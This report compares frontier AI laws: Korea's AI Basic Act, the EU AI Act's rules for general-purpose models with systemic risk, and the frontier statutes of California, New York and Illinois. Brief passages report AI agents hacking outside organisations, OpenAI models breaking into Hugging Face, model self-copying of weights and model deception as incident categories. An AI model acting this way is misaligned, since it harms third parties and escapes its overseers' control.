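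- It must set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to AI safety accidents.
- It must submit the results of this work to the science minister.

The Act leaves the methods and form of the submission to a ministerial notice and sets no deadline of its own for reporting an accident. It does not require the operator to publish anything about these risks or undergo an outside audit. Park thinks the ministry's safety guideline is too broad and ambiguous for companies to predict what they must do. The ministry assigns the Article 32 duties to developers, not sellers.

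### Which models qualify

In September 2025 the government said that no Korean or foreign model met the standard, but that it expected some to do so soon, according to Asia Business Daily. Park (2026) agrees that no Korean model reaches 10^26 operations, but thinks a few American ones probably do. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 3.8 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, but calls such figures speculative.

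Both of those models came out before September 2025, so the government's statement is hard to reconcile with the estimates. The government may not have trusted the estimates, or may have thought the models failed one of the other conditions. A developer knows its own training compute far better than the ministry does, and the duty does not depend on the ministry naming a model first. But until the ministry starts investigating, a developer that keeps quiet about a qualifying model runs little risk.

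### Fines, the grace period and the domestic representative

The ministry can order a company to correct a violation or suspend the activity. It can also fine companies up to 30 million won for violations such as ignoring an order, failing to tell users about high-impact or generative AI, or failing to appoint a required representative. For a company with 1 trillion won in annual revenue, the maximum fine equals 0.003% of a year's sales. A suspension order could cost far more, because the company would lose the product's Korean revenue.

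The grace period runs until at least 22 January 2027, and its exception for grave cases covers human rights abuses as well as deaths. The lawmaker Hwang Jeonga proposed delaying the rules themselves for three years, but the bill failed in committee. The duties are therefore already in force, and a company that ignores them is breaking the law, though it will probably face no penalty.

Article 36 requires large foreign operators to appoint a Korean representative in writing and report the appointment to the ministry. The representative deals with the government on the company's behalf. The requirement applies whether or not a company's AI is high-impact or high-performance, but a company that could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations would probably exceed one of the revenue thresholds.

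### One model under both definitions

Suppose a foreign developer trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations, a Korean software firm builds a loan-screening tool on it, and a bank buys the tool.

The developer's model passes the compute threshold, so the developer has the safety duties if the model also uses state-of-the-art technology and its risks are broad enough. The loan screening matters little here, because a general-purpose model's risks extend well beyond lending. Read literally, Article 32 might also apply to the software firm, because its loan tool is an AI system powered by a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The ministry avoids this result by assigning the safety duties to developers.

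The loan tool could separately be high-impact AI. The Act names loan assessments, and the guideline doesn't require them to be fully automated, as it does for hiring. If the tool rejects applicants or its score largely decides the outcome, the software firm has to review whether the tool is high-impact, notify the bank, carry out the Article 34 measures and try to assess the impact on applicants' rights. If loan officers treat the score as a minor factor, the tool probably isn't high-impact.

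Article 34 places the high-impact duties on operators that provide high-impact AI. The guidelines do not settle whether a general-purpose model counts as high-impact AI when someone else turns it into a loan tool. If it does, the model's developer also owes those duties and must plan for risks to borrowers it knows nothing about.

| Company | Safety duties (Article 32) | High-impact duties (Articles 33 to 35) |
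|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Yes, if the model meets all three conditions | Unclear |
| Software firm selling the loan tool | No, on the ministry's reading | Yes, if AI significantly affects the loan decision |
| Bank using the tool | No | No, because it is a user |

A company that both develops and sells an AI system has the duties of both roles, as Shin & Kim note. It would owe the safety duties, the high-impact duties, and the notices and labels for generative AI. But a bank that built the whole system for its own loans could try to avoid the high-impact duties with the argument that Kang described.

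Credit law may relieve the software firm of some of this work. The Korean law firm Daeryun writes that operators who comply with certain other statutes, including the Credit Information Act, count as having met their duties under the AI Basic Act. Park's list of sectors with such exemptions does not mention lending, so a firm would be wise to check the decree's schedule before relying on this one. Even if the exemption applies, it could not replace the safety duties under Article 32, which concern different risks.

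### "All roar, no bite"

In September 2025, privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min called the Act "largely an empty shell" in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. Min objected that the draft decree postponed fines, added nothing to the list of high-impact areas and set a compute threshold ten times the EU's. It also exempted sellers from separate measures if the developer had met its obligations. Min argued that few foreign companies would need a representative and that the maximum fine would not deter anyone. Min expected real oversight to come from Korea's data protection law and its stronger regulator.

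Civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, wanted an EU-style law that banned some AI practices outright. The Korean Act has no such bans, and when it took effect the groups accused it of ignoring citizens' safety and rights. Korea's human rights commission opposed any postponement and called for a stronger decree in December 2025.

The government argues that Korea should promote AI and impose only the "minimum necessary regulation", with a period of guidance before any fines, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. Existing laws cover cars, medical devices and nuclear plants, so a second set of duties might add cost without making anyone safer. Korean startups had also complained that they were unprepared.

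Some industry critics of the Act think even this version goes too far. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises the Act's "broad definitions" and "blunt regulatory triggers". The US trade association CCIA (2025) also raised serious concerns about how the ministry decides which systems are high-impact.

These complaints are more compatible than they seem, because ITIF is mostly describing the Act, while Min is mostly describing the decree. The Act's definition of high-impact AI is broad enough to cover a great many systems, but the ministry has chosen to apply it to very few. The guidelines do not bind courts, as Park notes, and a later minister could rewrite them without going to the National Assembly. Companies therefore face some legal risk from duties the ministry does not currently expect them to meet, while applicants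 and patients cannot rely on those duties for protection.

The evidence so far supports Min's view of high-impact AI. The ministry itself could name little beyond self-driving cars, and the final guideline excluded most tools that assist human decisions. It is too early to judge the safety duties. Their threshold matches the American frontier laws, and the models it was written for were only starting to appear. The ministry's actions after the grace period, especially its use of suspension orders, will be better evidence than the size of the fine.

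### Amendments up to December 2026

The National Assembly passed the Act knowing that it needed amending. When the bill went through the judiciary committee in December 2024, the chairman said it should set off "with the passenger doors open" and that later amendments could fix the remaining problems.

The amendments so far have mostly concerned promoting the industry. Changes that took effect in January and July 2026 reorganised the national AI committee, encouraged public bodies to buy AI products and supported groups with poor access to AI. Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared* describes plans to add women returning from career breaks and farm workers to these groups. This slightly affects high-impact AI, since Article 35 requires impact assessments to consider vulnerable groups. In October the Cabinet approved an amendment on sharing training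 data. None of these changes altered the definition of high-impact AI or the conditions for the safety duties.

Pending bills would widen the law's coverage. Lawmakers introduced nine amendment bills between late June and early August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (An, 2026). One, from the conservative Kim Sung-won, would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety, which could bring in models trained with less than 10^26 operations. Another, from Jeon Jong-deok of the left-wing Progressive Party, would add AI that significantly influences job placement, task allocation and personnel management.

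The government is preparing its own amendments, which a working group began drafting in September. According to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026), the national AI strategy committee decided on 6 November to revise the Basic Act and existing laws before creating new ones, but to write a separate law for defence and security, which the Act does not cover.

The committee's earlier action plan, which Park helped to shape, gives the best indication of what these changes might contain. In it, the committee told the ministry to make the Act protect the "affected person" instead of the "user", and to divide duties clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. In the loan example, the applicant would gain protection and the bank might take on duties. The committee also told the ministry to explicitly exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact category. The developer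 of the underlying model would then be responsible only for the model's safety under Article 32, and the software firm could no longer expect the developer to share the duties owed for the loan tool.

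## General-purpose models with systemic risk in the EU

The EU AI Act also regulates general-purpose AI models directly, regardless of how they are used. Every developer of such a model must document it and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk that arises from high-impact capabilities. As a rule of thumb, the basic duties start at 10^23 operations of training compute and the systemic-risk duties at 10^25, but neither number is the legal definition.

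The 10^25 figure is in the Act, while the 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also supply most of the detail on how the rules work. Like the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, they are not binding. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and, acting through its AI Office, is the only authority that can enforce the model rules.

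### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a model as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

Because developers cannot easily measure "significant generality", the Commission uses an indicative test. The model must be trained with more than 10^23 operations and be able to generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and one of the Act's recitals treats models of that size as general. The Commission chose language because a model that can generate it can also use it to store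 knowledge and reason.

A model's actual range of tasks overrides the test. An exceptionally versatile model is general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10^23 operations. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations passes both parts of the test, because it exceeds that threshold and produces text, but it is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe. The Commission reaches the same result for models that only compose songs or sharpen images. The EU's model rules would therefore not cover a model that can only drive a car, even one trained with 10^26 operations, although Korea's safety duties might.

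### Who counts as the developer

The duties fall on whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. Offering the model through a programming interface, download, chatbot or mobile app counts as placing it on the market. So do some internal uses, such as using the model to run a process that is essential to a service for customers. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the duties fall on the developer, not the repository's host.

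An American developer might license its model to a Canadian software firm, which builds it into an app and sells the app in the EU. The Commission would treat the model as being on the EU market and the American developer as responsible for it. If the developer had clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, the Canadian firm would take on the duties instead, even though it did not train the model.

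The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that fine-tunes its own model therefore does not create a new one, and has to keep the documentation up to date as the model changes.

### Duties of every developer and the open-source exemption

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties:

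- keep technical documentation on how the developer trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have reserved their works from use in training;
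- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before placing the model on the market.

Open-source developers do not have to provide either set of documentation or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

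The Commission interprets the open-source exemption strictly. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or requires a separate agreement from companies with more than a certain number of users. Developers also lose the exemption if they charge indirectly, for instance by offering the model only on a website with paid advertisements. They may sell optional support and forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights.

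The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A developer that publishes the weights of such a model has the same duties as one that keeps them secret.

### High-impact capabilities and the 10^25 presumption

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the models.

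High-impact capabilities must match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The Commission does not link it to any fixed level of ability. A model could therefore have high-impact capabilities at release and lack them two years later.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute is greater than 10^25 operations. The total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, as in this example:

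| Activity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^24 |
| Generating private synthetic training data | 1 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Total | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The presumption applies to this model, though its pre-training compute alone is well below the threshold. The developer must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including data it discarded in favour of better samples. It need not count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments or training a larger model that a smaller one is then trained to imitate, a process called distillation. A distilled model could therefore be very capable and still fall below the 10^25 threshold.

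Developers may use any estimation method that they believe is accurate to within 30%. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used as many as 1.17 × 10^25, so a model can exceed the 10^25 threshold even when its developer's estimate falls below it.

### Notification and rebuttal

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model passes the threshold or the developer knows that it will. Since companies plan large training runs well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before they start. A developer that plans a run of 4 × 10^25 operations may therefore have to notify the Commission before training begins. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer made it.

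The developer can argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The most natural argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which the developer can support with benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of them. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the argument is more likely to succeed for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations than for one trained with ten times as many.

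Developers cannot use safety measures to argue against a systemic-risk classification. If a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack but refuses to, the Commission still classifies it as having systemic risk. The refusals count only towards the developer's duty to reduce that risk.

The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day the developer learns of the decision, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. This is stricter than Korea's approach, which makes state-of-the-art technology and broad risks part of the definition itself. Under the EU rules, a developer whose model passes the compute threshold has the duties until it persuades the Commission otherwise.

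The notification rule is less clear for models below the threshold. Article 52 requires notification of any model with high-impact capabilities, but the Commission's guidelines list only two triggers so far, which are training a model with more than 10^25 operations and modifying a model with systemic risk heavily enough to count as its developer. A company that matched the best models with only 9 × 10^24 operations would have systemic-risk duties under Article 51, but on the Commission's reading it would not have to notify anyone.

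### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate such a model itself. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Annex XIII of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, sets out what the Commission must take into account:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
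- training compute, or other indications of it such as cost, training time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it has access to;
- the model's reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end users.

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reaching that number satisfies only one of the criteria, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model.

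The criteria could in principle cover a mediocre model that many European companies use, since Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. That fits poorly with the definition of systemic risk, which ties the risk to high-impact capabilities, so a developer that the Commission designated mainly because of its customer numbers would have reasonable grounds to challenge the designation in court.

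The developer of a designated model has the systemic-risk duties from the day it learns of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose developer should have notified the Commission and did not. That developer's duties apply from when the model met the condition, and it may have to pay a fine.

### The extra duties

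A model with systemic risk carries the duties of Article 53 and four more under Article 55, as set out on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from its development, release or use;
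- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The AI Office counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident, and does the same when a model copies its own weights outside its developer's control. The Act does not set a number of days for reporting such incidents.

| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
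|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification of the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

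### When someone who modifies a model becomes its developer

The Commission treats a company that fine-tunes another company's model as the developer of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The threshold is different if the modifying company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it. It is then a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The results can be odd, as these examples show:

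| Original model's compute | Compute used to modify it | Threshold | Does the modifier become a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25, published | 5 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^25 | No |
| 3 × 10^25, but impossible for the modifier to find out or estimate | 5 × 10^24 | About 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes, of a model with systemic risk |
| 9 × 10^24, published | 4 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | Yes, and the total of 1.3 × 10^25 probably triggers the presumption |

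The first two companies do the same work, but the second has heavier duties because the original developer kept its compute secret. In the last example, neither company's own training reaches 10^25, but the presumption probably applies because the Commission counts the compute behind existing weights when a developer builds on them.

A company that becomes a developer this way has to document only its modification and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. The Commission's reason is that the original developer could not have foreseen such a large change.

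The European Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. A software firm that builds a loan-screening tool on a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would have to use more than 10^26 operations of its own to count as the model's developer. It would still have separate duties as the provider of a high-risk system.

The one-third compute rule is a poor measure of safety risk. Someone who downloads an open model can remove much of its safety training with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and the modified model may be far more dangerous. In principle this could qualify as a significant change in systemic risk, since the rule is only indicative. But the change would not qualify under the rule itself, and the Commission has not explained when it would depart from it.

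### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice turns them into specific measures. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission and the member states have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter, which lists the systemic risks to assess, is for developers of models with systemic risk.

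Signing the Code is voluntary, but it changes how the AI Office supervises a developer. The Office focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. Developers that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in another way, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A developer may also opt out of a chapter, but must then show in another way that it meets the corresponding duties.

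Following the Code does not guarantee that a developer complies with the Act. Only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a legal presumption of compliance. The Code is meant to serve until those standards are ready. The Commission may, however, reduce a fine for a developer that has carried out the Code's commitments.

Parts of the Code still need interpretation. Commitment 8, for example, requires developers of models with systemic risk to decide who is responsible for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must describe this division in their safety frameworks and provide enough staff, money, information and computing power to those responsible. Because developers needed clarification on who should do what, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of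 Practice* (October 2026) offers a legal analysis and a detailed checklist.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies throughout a model's life, so a developer that keeps updating a model from early 2025 may have longer to comply than one that starts a new model.

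Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to:

- demand information and documents (Article 91);
- evaluate a model, and demand access to it for that purpose (Article 92);
- require a developer to reduce risks, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it (Article 93);
- fine the developer (Article 101).

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can also be fined for refusing an information request. Recall would be much less effective for an open model, since the developer cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

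The AI Office plans to start with technical discussions with developers rather than fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these discussions the Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. It also says that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. The Office still sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

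The AI Office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. After OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively. The Office now has a complaint tool for the public, a channel for companies that build on others' models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful for finding unreported models, because outsiders rarely know a model's training compute.

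### Designations and the threshold so far

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. No official list or designation appears to have been public by early December 2026. The extra duties apply automatically once a model has high-impact capabilities, even if the model is not on a list. Without a list, however, a European company building on a model has no official place to check whether the model's developer has these duties.

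ChatGPT was designated on 31 August 2026 under a separate law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates large online platforms and search engines. The designation applies to the service and does not give the underlying model systemic-risk status under the AI Act. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Reddit and Roblox received the same designation that day.

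The 10^25 threshold also remains unchanged after the Digital Omnibus, though the Commission describes it as "currently under review". Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do by delegated act, without new legislation.

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

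If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the figure in Korea and the three American states, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission could still designate it, but would have to justify doing so. For now, the developer has to show why its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk, which should become easier as the model falls further behind newer ones.

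## Frontier models and large developers in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois use training compute to decide which developers their frontier laws cover, and annual revenue to decide how much each developer must do. The definitions are almost identical because New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copied theirs from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025).

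### The definitions in detail

The RAISE Act's current text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 amending bill. Like the Illinois Act, it defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue. A foundation model must be "designed for generality of output", which excludes a weather model. Revenue means gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its owner. A small laboratory owned by a large retailer therefore counts as large, but not if the retailer holds only a minority stake without control.

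New York and Illinois both include compute from the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the same rule in SB 53. Unlike the EU guidelines, the New York and Illinois statutes don't mention compute used to generate synthetic data or give a margin of error for estimates.

The three laws use slightly different wording for when a company becomes a frontier developer. California and New York include anyone who "intends to use" enough compute, so a company that starts a run planned at 3 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day. Illinois omits those words and covers a person who "initiates the training of" a frontier model. A company could therefore argue that a partly trained model that has not yet used 10^26 operations is not a frontier model. A court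 would probably reject that argument, because it would leave "initiates" with almost no effect.

Companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The definitions are harder to apply to a company that continues training someone else's model. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and another adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.3 × 10^26 appears to make the result a frontier model. But in California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used the required compute or intend to, and neither company did. Read literally, these laws could leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. Illinois's shorter definition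 makes it easier to hold the second company responsible. The EU's one-third test has oddities, but it gives an answer in such cases.

### From SB 1047 to a revenue test

California's first attempt at a frontier law, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

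Newsom then convened a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement that report, and as "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 kept the compute threshold that the veto message had criticised, but it mostly requires disclosure, so if the threshold covers the wrong models, the burden on developers is smaller than it would have been under SB 1047.

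The legislature added SB 53's revenue test only in September 2025, when it split the single category of "large developer" in earlier drafts into frontier developers and large frontier developers. The change addressed a complaint that critics had made throughout the debate over SB 1047, that the rules would crush startups. A startup can write a short report about a new model, but a safety framework, regular risk assessments and the staff to carry them out cost much more.

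A revenue test is also easier to apply than a cost test. Companies already calculate their revenue, whereas the cost of a training run depends on how a developer values chips it owns or rents at a discount. The price of compute falls over time. If a run of 10^26 operations cost $120 million one year and the price then halved, the same run would fall below a $100 million threshold, although the model would be just as capable.

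But revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance and is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a laboratory could raise $5 billion, spend much of it on training and still not count as a large frontier developer.

### How New York changed its test

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had settled on its revenue test. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), that version applied only to "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. It defined a frontier model in two ways:

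- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million;
- a model made by distilling such a model, if the compute for this cost more than $5 million.

The 2025 version also barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, a common practice in New York known as a chapter amendment. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amendment replaced the entire 2025 text with one based on California's, removing the two cost tests, the distillation clause and the bar on risky releases.

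The change moved some developers into the law and others out, as these examples show. The compute costs are assumptions.

| Developer and model | New York's 2025 text | New York's current text |
|---|---|---|
| Startup with $50 million in revenue; 2 × 10^26 operations costing $150 million | Covered, with all duties | Frontier developer, with the lighter duties |
| Company with $20 billion in revenue; 1.5 × 10^26 operations costing $80 million; no other large model | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
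| The same company's first model; 9 × 10^25 operations costing $60 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Model distilled with $20 million of compute and 5 × 10^25 operations, by a developer that spent $300 million training the original | Distilled model covered | Distilled model not covered; the original still is |

The distillation clause had limited reach because a developer still had to have spent more than $100 million on frontier models to count as a large developer. A startup that distilled a rival's model for $10 million would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause mainly affected leading companies that distil their own largest models into cheaper ones and sell those to the public. Under the current text, such a company must still publish a safety framework for the original model, but no state requires a transparency report for the distilled version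 if training that version used 10^26 operations or fewer.

Stricter proposals have generally failed in other states too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had gained little support, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law.

### What every frontier developer must do

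The Illinois General Assembly's text, like New York's, applies the transparency and incident-reporting duties to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Some commentaries suggest that these laws concern only large companies. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, for example, describes both duties as falling on "large frontier developers".

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the developer's website and contact method, the release date, the supported languages and output types, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer may include this information in the model card it would probably publish anyway.

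Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, which include certain serious harms and some kinds of deception by a model. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. California and Illinois forbid them from retaliating against employees working on these risks who report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. New York's RAISE Act has no such section, so employees there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

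### What large frontier developers must add

A large frontier developer must also write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and when it uses outside assessors. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with the reasons for it.

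None of the states prescribes the framework's conclusions. Each developer sets its own risk thresholds and can be penalized for not following them, which gives it a reason to keep its promises vague. New York's law leaves slightly less room for vagueness because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while Illinois requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each one.

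A large developer's transparency report must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the developer sends the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use.

Supporters of this approach defend it as a way of learning. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may come after the harm. It proposes that companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence while governments check their claims. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's expert group and now works at Anthropic, so the paper is not a neutral assessment of SB 53. John Bailey reaches a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws from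 the more conservative American Enterprise Institute. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

### Where the laws still differ

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency that receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General |
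| Disclosure statement by large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Large developers pay the agency's costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | As in New York |

The disclosure statement is a registration filing that names the company's owners and contact people. New York requires one in the same circumstances as Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists this filing as a duty under all three laws, but California's SB 53 does not require it.

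New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed, which should show the public which companies accept that they are large developers. The lists won't include startups, however large their models. The EU has not yet published its list of models with systemic risk. In both states, a company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. Both statutes apply this penalty to anyone who operates a "large frontier model". Neither defines the term, but it presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

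Of the three states, New York gives its regulator the most room to develop the law. The new office can adopt regulations and consider requiring developers to report or publish more, such as what happened after an incident. New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities, while Illinois does not.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. An early draft of California's SB 53 also required them, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill. The bill tracker LegiPlex lists annual audits in its summary of SB 53 because of that early draft.

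Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* correctly gives 1 January 2027 as the Illinois Act's effective date, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. During 2027, a large developer's transparency report must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause few problems, since California already requires a framework and New York will from January 2027.

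A company that first becomes large after the start date has 90 days before the audit duty begins. For example, if its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it counts as large from 1 January 2029 and must hire auditors from 1 April.

The auditor must have staff or contractors with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

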